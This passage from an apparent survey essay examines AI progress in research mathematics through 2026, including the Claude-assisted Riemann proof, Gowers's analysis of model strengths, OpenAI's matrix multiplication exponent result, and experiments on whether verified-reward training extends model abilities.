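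In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge described what he and Claude each did. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts how many times a function vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge found a toy problem in which two very different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated vanishing with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To count primes up to X, the chain needs about √X links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens like it.

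So AI went beyond the level of a good professor. It went from contest problems to the most famous problem in mathematics in about ten months, if Litt's assessment in January was right. But the kinds of human help varied too much to call this steady progress. OpenAI's October results mostly needed only a prompt, whereas the Riemann proof needed a professional number theorist to choose the approach.

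### Gowers's analysis in August

Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) a few days after OpenAI released the ten solutions. He called the solutions extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models were better than people at every part of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would have produced a flood of results.

Gowers also noticed that nearly all of the best-known successes were counterexamples, or at least examples of objects that nobody had managed to construct. The models could prove difficult general statements too, but their best theorems were not as strong as their best counterexamples. He didn't think the logical form of the statements explained this, because mathematicians can often restate a theorem as a claim that something exists, and they look for helpful objects in the middle of most proofs.

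His explanation was that models can draw on a great deal of mathematical knowledge and make many failed attempts. This suits problems where the best method is to try a lot of fairly ordinary ideas until one works. Gowers lists eight ways of searching for an example, and The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* counts four that benefit from many attempts, such as trying standard examples or picking one at random. Others require judging whether an approach is making progress, such as making a guess, working out exactly why it fails and using that to make a better guess.

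Gowers calls this sense a "nose", and it matters most when a proof takes many steps. If a proof takes twelve steps and there are ten plausible moves at each step, there are a trillion possible paths. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten moves each time has only 4,096 paths to consider. A machine that works a million times faster but can't rule out any moves would still need as long as the mathematician would take to check a million paths, so speed makes up for a poor nose only on short searches.

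He gave two reasons why models might not develop a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing just by getting bigger. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, so models see few examples of mathematicians deciding to give up on an idea. And a machine that can try everything gains little from learning what to skip. His own experience with GPT-5.6 Pro supported this view. It would report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. On two other occasions, however, it solved at the first attempt a problem that he had spent considerable time on, The Decoder reports.

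### What the autumn did to the analysis

Gowers had expected his remarks to date quickly, and the one about counterexamples did. Just over three months after his post, AI's best theorems were at least as strong as its best counterexamples. The fluid results fit his remark, because each constructs a flow that breaks down, but the Riemann hypothesis does not. The hypothesis is that the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which no single example could prove. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. Roughly, this means that some polynomials that are easy to define are extremely slow to calculate by any method, which is also a claim about every case.

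The October release resembles the flood that he said was missing, but hundreds of results could come either from a machine that led everyone in all parts of mathematics or from one that was good at some kinds of problem and went through a very long list. The failure rate would help to distinguish the two. In May a DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. At that rate, a company could get hundreds of solutions by trying more than ten thousand problems. OpenAI's rate in October was probably much higher, but it can't be calculated from the number of successes alone.

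It is harder to say whether models can sense which approaches are promising. In August, Anthropic had Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis with very little guidance. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed, 60 subordinate copies of Claude did the checking, and the staff mostly told it to keep going. It reached a smaller result about the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to prove the hypothesis using any of its approaches. In November, Alpöge provided a different approach and Claude completed the proof.

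This is what one would expect if Gowers was right, since the human contribution was knowing which simple case was worth extending. But the comparison isn't controlled, because Anthropic may have used a better model the second time. Claude also had to make many choices after Alpöge's hint, in an argument too long for blind search to have found. By November, at least one model apparently had good enough judgment to find a very long proof once an expert had suggested the right direction, though nobody has shown that it could have chosen that direction itself.

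Gowers also said that a machine proof comparable to the 2016 proof on the cap-set problem would convince him. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie in a line. The 2016 proof gave a much better bound than earlier proofs, using a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and mathematicians rushed to find out what else the method could do. He would want a machine's proof to be as surprising, as hard to find by accident, and as natural in hindsight.

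The unit distance result led to a similar rush, but Gowers knew of it in August and did not count it. The Riemann proof is a better candidate. Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, found it astonishing, and other people quickly started work on it. VentureBeat reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators soon rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, which suggests that most of the original 17 million were unnecessary. But a proof can seem natural in hindsight only to someone who understands it, and Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026)). It is not yet clear whether the proof meets Gowers's standard, and if it does, some of the credit will go to Alpöge.

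### Choosing problems and building theories

People chose almost all the problems that AI solved in these years. Erdős had posed many of them decades earlier, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each for others. The nearest thing to an exception is the August result on the zeros, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of its request. When Claude could not prove the hypothesis, it volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and suggested that a number theorist check them. Noticing that a failed attempt contains something worth publishing is a small part of choosing problems.

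AlphaEvolve led to a more unexpected discovery in October 2025. Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians were studying networks that describe the ways to shuffle a pack of cards, looking for the parts that were most complicated by a certain measure. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines that found good ones. Ellenberg noticed that the program simplified to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, and the group worked out that it was building enormous cubes in many dimensions. These cubes had gone unnoticed for 50 years. AlphaEvolve had not been asked to look for cubes and could not judge that they were interesting. People supplied the concept, as Lenat did when he recognised numbers in the rows of Ts.

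Gowers had raised this worry in May. In his own field, combinatorics, people usually start with a question and work backwards from it. In other fields they often start with some ideas and see where they lead, which requires a way to tell interesting observations from dull ones. He didn't know how good the models would be at making that distinction. The autumn's results provide little evidence about this, since nearly all of them answer questions that somebody had already asked.

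AI has helped set records for the rank of elliptic curves without settling the open question of whether ranks have an upper limit. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank is the number of independent points, with fractions as coordinates, needed to generate endlessly many others. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and nobody reached 29 until 2024. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) reports a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and another of at least 31 three days later, both found by Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell with Claude. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* prints the prompt, which consists mostly of a definition of rank and a request for a curve with 30 independent points.

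A computer can confirm such a record by checking that the points lie on the curve and are independent, so these two quick advances may be the kind of spurt that Cunningham and colleagues expect in easily checked work. Mathematicians will need a proof or a construction that covers infinitely many curves to find out whether ranks have a limit, and more records won't provide one.

In August Schneier could find no case of AI developing a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The Riemann proof might be the first. Understanding AI reports that Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Early descriptions of the proof sound more like a new connection. Torres quotes one number theorist as saying that the argument draws on most of the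 number theory of the past 50 years. It will take time to learn whether the chain of theta lifts is useful elsewhere. If it is, people may come to see it as a new theory, and Claude will deserve much of the credit.

The delay also affects the choice of problems. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, not just answers. His practical reason is that people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to ask about it. If machines produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, the choice of problems will get worse unless the machines learn to make it themselves.

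### How far past human level

AI is already much faster than people at finding proofs. It did a week or two of Rajagopal's work in less than an hour. When a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a new result on the gaps between prime numbers, several AI companies announced numerically stronger ones within days, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*. AI's lead is smaller if one counts the time it takes to understand a proof. Software checked the Riemann proof in a day, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. This delay will slow human mathematicians more than machines, which can build on a theorem in Lean whether or not anyone understands why it is true.

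Companies can also put more copies of an AI to work on a problem than there are people who understand it, limited mainly by money. The reported prices are hard to compare because some leave out failed attempts. DeepMind's Erdős work cost a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was $300 for each of the 353 attempts, the nine solutions cost about $12,000 each. OpenAI's August solutions would have cost up to $20,000 each if one attempt in ten succeeded. Both figures are much less than the cost of employing a mathematician for a year. A company can also spend a thousand times as much on one hard problem, as happened with Navier–Stokes, but that money bought a solution only after people had found the right approach.

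There is least evidence about the quality of AI's mathematical ideas. By November 2026 AI could match or exceed the best mathematicians at finding counterexamples, and with an expert's guidance it could prove theorems that nobody had been able to prove. Most of the ideas that specialists had understood by then were within human reach. Gowers noticed that experts were often amazed at first, then decided that a suitable person with a small hint could have found the argument quite easily. Claude's contributions to the Riemann proof may be an exception. No published result showed a machine choosing problems or inventing concepts as well as the best people do, so there was not yet a human-level creative AI mathematician in the full sense. The extension premise has held so far for the parts of mathematics that a computer can check. In the other parts, AI has not yet reached human level, which is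 where the premise starts.

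## Whether mathematical discoveries make AI systems better

A machine mathematician could improve AI through its results alone, if engineers used them. A good test case came in the autumn of 2026, when an OpenAI model settled how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices must grow with their size.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A neural network stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and each layer multiplies its input by them. In Patel's interview *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, calls matrix multiplication the main function that AI chips are meant to compute.

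The textbook way to multiply two matrices is to multiply each row of the first by each column of the second, number by number, and add up the results. For n × n matrices, the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, which makes n³ in all. The exponent ω describes how slowly the number of steps can grow with n using the best possible method. For any power x above ω, some method needs at most a constant times n^x steps, and for any power below ω, no method does. Since the answer has n² entries, ω can't be less than 2.

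In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found that ω is less than 3. He cut each matrix into four blocks. The textbook method then needs eight multiplications of blocks, but Strassen needed only seven because he first added and subtracted blocks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains that he could repeat this trick on the blocks, and on the blocks inside those. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and 7 is about 2^2.81, so the exponent falls to about 2.81.

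| Exponent | Where it comes from | Steps for two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | textbook method | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | best bound before October 2026 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's model, 2026 | 1 billion |
| 2 | lowest value anyone could have hoped for | 100 million |

Progress had almost stopped by 1990, when the record exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.376. Lowering it to 2.371 took another 36 years. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, one of the last improvements from the older approach, lowered the exponent by less than 0.00002. It came out in October 2026, the same month OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25.

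The model's main idea concerned polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version of it that is fairly easy to follow. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial A, in the variable z, by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_(c+1). That looks like c + 1 multiplications, but c are enough:

1. Form the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiply each of them by A.
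2. Multiply the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and add them up. Almost everything cancels, which leaves AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1).
3. If c is large enough, these two products involve different powers of z, so one can read off AP₁. The differences then give all the other products in turn.
4. There is also a gap between the two products where every coefficient is zero. With a small change to the inputs, part of one further product lands in this gap.

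So c multiplications give c + 2 results, although the last is only partial. The drawback is that the polynomials in step 1 are slightly longer than the original ones. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns it into a method for matrices. Its exponent can be brought as close as one likes to (3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c), which is about 2.37 when c is 10. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4.

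On 24 November OpenAI's model proved that no method can do better, so the exponent, ω, is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff outlines the proof in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to see whether any item appears twice. If ω were below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into one smaller than this task allows. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had announced in September that ω was 2. The two values can't both be right, and only OpenAI's has a proof in Lean.

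### Why the new exponent did not speed up AI

None of this made any AI system faster, as NDTV pointed out when it reported the November result. The exponent describes how work grows as matrices get bigger. It is a poor guide to the amount of work at any particular size, because the number of steps is n^2.25 multiplied by a constant that can be huge.

If the constant were a million, the new method would beat the textbook method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows and columns. A single matrix of that size has 10^16 entries, enough to fill the memory of roughly 100,000 leading AI chips, whereas the matrices inside a language model usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. Pass gives no figure for the constants in his own algorithm, but he says they are "enormous" and calls the algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that would be worth using only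 on impossibly large inputs. OpenAI's original proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

Memory is another obstacle, and it affects even Strassen's method, whose constant is small. His seven multiplications require 18 additions and subtractions of blocks, compared with four additions in the textbook method. An AI chip can do hundreds of calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number from its main memory. When it multiplies two large blocks, it uses each number it fetches many times, but when it adds them, it uses each number only once and then has to write the answer back. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this extra memory traffic often cancels the time saved on multiplication. Any net saving depends on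 the shape of the matrices and on the chip.

### What a lower bound means for self-improvement

The October result left open the possibility that somebody would find a practical version. Before the November result, people could also hope for an exponent of 2, which would have cut the work in the table by another factor of ten. The November result proved that nobody can reach that exponent, however intelligent they are. This is a small example of the kind of ceiling that Good and Hutter considered for intelligence as a whole.

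The limit is a long way from current practice, though. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound of half of n^2.25 multiplications and divisions for n × n matrices, but this part of the work is not yet in Lean. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices the bound is 500 million, 2,000 times fewer than the trillion multiplications in the textbook method. For 4 × 4 matrices it is 12, and the best method that Kasanmascheff mentions uses 48. The theorem doesn't rule out usable methods in these gaps, but there may be none.

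The theorem is also about exact multiplication, which AI doesn't need. Developers already round the numbers in their models to 16 or 8 bits and design models that use only some of their weights for each token. These changes reduce the work by altering the calculation, so a theorem about the original calculation doesn't limit them.

A few days later, outside researchers noticed that the paper contained another limit. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), the model had shown that the number of steps needed to check a list for repeats with simple logic gates grows faster than the list. Computer scientists had wanted a limit like this since the early 1970s. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thought it might matter more than the matrix result. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy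 to solve. Zamir raised his odds that someone will settle it from perhaps 1% to perhaps 5%.

If P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, then a proof would be a limit too, and a far more sweeping one. Many of the great open questions in theoretical computer science ask what computers can't do quickly. A machine could answer one after another, do some of the best mathematics of the century, and run no faster at the end of it. (It might save people from looking for methods that don't exist, which is worth something.)

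### Fourier transforms and very long numbers

Faster methods for two other basic calculations appeared the same autumn, and they have even less practical value. One calculation is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n samples. The other is multiplying two n-bit whole numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven had already reduced this to n log n steps in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Strassen and Arnold Schönhage had conjectured in 1971 that this was possible.

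The first methods to beat n log n for the Fourier transform barely did so. In *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, Yao and Liu (2026) calculate the saving for one of them, which takes about n(log n)^0.997 steps. If the constants are equal, it saves about 1% of the work with a million samples. Halving the work would require a number of samples about 10^100 binary digits long.

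OpenAI's November paper on the Fourier transform went much further. Its methods get arbitrarily close to n√(log n) steps, and it proves that no circuit of the standard kind can beat that by more than a constant factor. For a million samples, √(log n) is about 4.5 and log n is about 20, so the transform would be more than four times as fast if the constants were equal. They almost certainly are not. Even if they were, leading language models would gain little, because they make little use of Fourier transforms.

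OpenAI's model also beat n log n for multiplying whole numbers. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* calls this probably the most shocking result of the October release, because so few people had expected anyone to break the barrier even slightly. It adds that the result isn't practical. Harvey and van der Hoeven's n log n method wasn't practical either. The blog post *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019) notes that their estimates apply only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits, although nobody had yet tuned the method. A widely used software library for long numbers instead used Schönhage and Strassen's older method, which is slower in theory. None of these methods would help AI chips, which mostly multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

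### AlphaEvolve and working code

The clearest case of an AI system speeding up AI training involved much less advanced mathematics. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up one of the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's main language model. A chip can't hold a whole large matrix in its fastest memory, so it works through the matrix in pieces, whose best size depends on the chip and the matrix. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the size made this operation 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it made one version of a widely used routine called FlashAttention 32% faster.

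At the same time, DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found how to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. This discovery got most of the attention from mathematicians, but a different improvement sped up Gemini. AlphaEvolve found that improvement by running its programs on real chips, with matrices of the sizes Gemini uses, and timing them. The timings include the effects of const  factors and memory traffic, which the exponent leaves out.

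The gains are real but small. If the training efficiency of language models triples every year, as one of the estimates behind r suggests, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. DeepMind could also make that saving only once. To sustain a feedback loop, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding such savings, and Cunningham and colleagues think the easy ones may run out.

Strassen-style shortcuts have also started to make AI models faster. FalconGEMM, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, keeps intermediate results on the chip where possible instead of sending them to main memory and back. It also predicts for each shape of matrix whether a shortcut is worth using, and which one. The choices include schemes discovered by AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program from 2022. One of these multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix with 47 multiplications instead of the usual 60. Zhu and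 colleagues report speeds 8% to 18% above those of standard software. For three existing AI models, including DeepSeek-R1, the stage in which the model reads its prompt became 11% to 18% faster on average.

So mathematics discovered by AI can make AI faster. But in this case Strassen had the basic idea in 1969, AlphaTensor added its schemes in 2022, and getting a gain of less than 20% still took a lot of engineering.

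### How much of AI research is mathematics

The 23% improvement in one operation shortened training by only 1% because that operation took up about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

The same arithmetic applies to research. If mathematics makes up a share s of the work in a project and a machine does that share instantly, a share 1 − s remains, so the project goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

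| Share of the work | Speed-up if the machine does it ten times as fast | Speed-up if the machine does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

In the top row, an AI mathematician ten times as fast as a person provides nearly all of the benefit, and an infinitely fast one adds only another 1%.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable measurement of how much of AI research is mathematics, but it may well be less than a tenth. Researchers use mathematics all the time, but most of it is easy by mathematicians' standards. The standard way of training a network, for example, relies on a rule from first-year calculus. The hard part is finding out which designs and data work, which researchers mostly do by trying them. In 2020 the Google researcher Noam Shazeer published changes to the transformer that improved its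 results, but he offered no explanation of why they worked.

Theory has also been misleading. Many neural networks with far more weights than training examples have done very well on new data. Researchers trained them even though classical statistics suggested that they would memorise the examples and do badly on anything new.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* arranges the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. AI has succeeded first in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, where reasoning alone can settle a question. Physics is safer because its theories must ultimately be tested by experiment. AI research is much more like physics than like theoretical computer science. A proof can show that an algorithm gives the right answer in a certain number of steps, but researchers have to train a model and test it to find out whether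 a new design will write better programs.

The limit of 1/(1 − s) assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. If first-rate mathematics became almost free, researchers would find uses for it that nobody would pay for today. A machine mathematician would also be worth much more to an AI company that had already automated most of its other research. If nothing else is automated, automating a tenth of the work speeds research up by the factor of 1.11 in the table. But if machines already did 80% of the work instantly, research would be going five times as fast, and automating another tenth of the original work would make it ten times as fast.

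### Whether theory could replace experiments

A believer in the mathematical route can reply that AI research relies on experiments only because its theory is so poor. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it. If a machine developed a good theory of how networks learn, companies could calculate what they now find out by training models. Mathematics would then make up more of the work, with less need for experiments.

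Mathematical discoveries have already made AI systems better on a small scale. Before training a network, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. The best settings normally depend on the size of the network, so settings tuned on a small model may be wrong for a large one, and tuning the large one directly takes a great deal of computation. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues studied mathematically what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide, and used this to derive a way of adjusting the settings that keeps the best choices roughly the same at every size. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took only 7% as much computation as training the large model.

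This kind of result is directly relevant to the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, because it lets researchers use small experiments in place of large ones. A machine that produced many such theories might advance AI more than any improvement in matrix multiplication would.

Theory may only go so far, because a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. A language model's training data includes a large part of everything people have written, which no mathematical definition covers. A theorem has to assume something about the data, and checking whether that assumption holds for real text takes an experiment. Developers can use Yang and Hu's method to set the learning rate for a given design, but not to choose the design or the training data. The best-known proofs of 2026 don't help with this either, because none of them is about how networks learn.

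A direct test would be to have a machine mathematician predict from theory how well, say, 50 designs that nobody has trained will perform at full size. Researchers would make their own predictions from small trial runs, and a company would then train enough of the designs to see whose predictions were more accurate. If the machine did better while using much less compute, mathematics would have started to replace experiments. Over a longer period, if theory were replacing experiments, companies would use less compute on experiments relative to final training runs, while their models kept improving at least as fast as before.

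## Experiments on training AI for mathematics

The theorems that AI proved in 2026 have so far done little to improve AI, but the training behind them, which relies partly on verified rewards, might do more. The extension premise is supported if such training can take a model beyond the human work it learned from, and the transfer premise is supported if the training also makes the model better at other things, especially AI research. Most of the controlled experiments on these two questions used small open-weight models.

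### How a prover trains itself

AlphaProof was one of the two DeepMind programs that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it learned:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof's own language model proposed steps, and the program searched for a sequence of them that proved or disproved each statement.
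3. Lean checked the result.
4. The training algorithm, taken from AlphaZero, made the language model more likely to propose steps like those in the proofs that passed.
5. The improved model could then solve harder problems, whose proofs improved it again.

AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way over several weeks. Because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, even a badly translated problem could be useful practice.

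The system kept training during the contest. When it could not solve a problem, it made up variations, proved some of them and learned from the proofs until it could solve the original. This partly addresses the difficulty of finding practice problems that are neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. The system solved three of the six contest problems, including one that only five of the 609 human contestants solved. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

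Other Lean provers use much the same loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces it to expert iteration, in which a program generates problems of intermediate difficulty, attempts them, adds its successes to its training data and retrains.

When training general language models, developers often compare only the model's final answer with the known one, which is easier than checking the reasoning. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a correct argument.

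### Arora's case for a superhuman mathematician

Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks loops like this could produce a superhuman mathematician. In a September 2025 talk, he asked his audience to imagine the set of all possible theorems, of which people have proved only some. He defined a superhuman AI mathematician as "one that can prove more theorems than humans have" (Mols, 2025).

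According to *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025), Arora's argument starts from the fact that a machine doesn't get tired and can learn from feedback. In most subjects people have to provide the feedback, but in mathematics a proof checker can do it. Arora expects machines to generate the questions too, so no part of the training loop would have to wait for a person.

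In the abstract of the talk *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora names two beliefs that make people sceptical. One is that human training data limits what AI can do. The loop is a direct answer to this, since a proof that Lean accepts is good training material whether or not any person could have written it. The other is that famous theorems stand in the way. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and computer scientists know of many problems that probably have no fast general method. But these limits apply to people too, so they are no reason to think a machine can't overtake us.

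Arora's definition is the weak point because it measures quantity, so a machine could satisfy it by proving a trillion sums. To be superhuman in quality, the machine would have to reach ideas that its starting model could not. Arora has some evidence on this from provers built at Princeton. The abstract for a later Princeton University talk, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, says AI systems can sometimes escape "cognitive wells", where a model's reasoning gets stuck. One of the group's systems did very well on olympiad-style proofs at a cost of $20 to $30 per problem. The abstract also says that important hurdles remain.

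### Does training add ability?

When Arora spoke, researchers already disagreed about whether a model can go beyond the abilities it started with. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models after training with verified rewards. Each model got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call the share of problems solved within k attempts "pass@k".

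The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

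A simple example shows how both can happen. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each of two problems. Its first-attempt score is 5%, but given 256 attempts at each problem, it is almost certain to solve both. Now suppose training raises the chance to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The first-attempt score rises to 40%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it makes.

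Yue and colleagues concluded that training with verified rewards makes a model produce its best existing solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. On a set of contest problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions did learn to solve more problems. If training with verified rewards never did more than Yue and colleagues found, AlphaProof's loop would stop improving a model once it could reliably solve every problem it could already solve occasionally.

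In the main reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a base model given hundreds of attempts gets many answers right by luck. They used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. On this stricter test, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. They also proved that if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common on average.

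Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems in a school arithmetic dataset, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible. The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes the model already reasons soundly some of the time. A prover that uses Lean avoids the problem of lucky guesses altogether.

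### Where new ability comes from

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most base models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. (This is Xiang Yue; Yang Yue led the earlier comparison.) The models had only 100 million weights and were trained on invented word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations.

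The researchers then trained the models with rewards on problems of different lengths. Practice on familiar lengths made the models more reliable but didn't extend their range. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, did extend it. They solved more problems within 128 attempts, even at 15 to 20 operations, where they had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Practice on problems that were much too hard didn't help, because the models never solved them and so received no rewards.

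So both sides of the dispute could be right about their own experiments. Training adds ability when the problems are at what Zhang and colleagues call the "edge of competence", and this edge moves outwards as the model improves. AlphaProof's made-up variations were a way of finding problems near this edge.

A model can also become able to solve new problems when its existing skills become more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound in a long argument. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. If training raises the per-step rate to 98%, the chance rises to about one in eight. The model can then solve a problem that it would never have solved in practice, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

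Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, examined whether training enabled a standard model with 7 billion weights to solve new problems. They tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number it could solve fell.

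The researchers blame the training for putting effort into problems the model could already solve. The model made eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeded, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further practice on it could only make the model favour one solution over others. When the researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it could learn only what to avoid, but it still solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did on two difficult tests.

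The gains were small, though. The method they finally recommended raised the 256-attempt score from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 edition of a 30-problem school contest, a gain of three problems, and made almost no difference on two larger tests. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

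In these experiments, models learn to build longer chains of old strategies more easily than they find new ones. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a model with 1.5 billion weights puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic. Some puzzles required carrying out a list of operations, and others required working out which number the operations had started from. They taught one version of the model to reason forwards, another to reason backwards, and a third to do either, then trained all three with rewards on longer puzzles. The third version learned which method suited which puzzle and got at least 95% right. The other two stuck at roughly 60% and 50%, and neither discovered the method it was missing, although that method was the reverse of its own.

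*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar result. Training greatly improved single skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy, and models that had mastered two skills separately usually couldn't combine them. But combining skills does seem to be teachable. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-weight model then scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles, as well as puzzles whose solutions had shapes they had never practised, though some shapes remained difficult.

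These results support part of Arora's case. A model can go beyond its starting material by becoming more reliable, following longer arguments and combining what it knows. None of these experiments shows a model inventing a really new method, and Klainerman doubts that optimisation can produce one.

### From small models to leading ones

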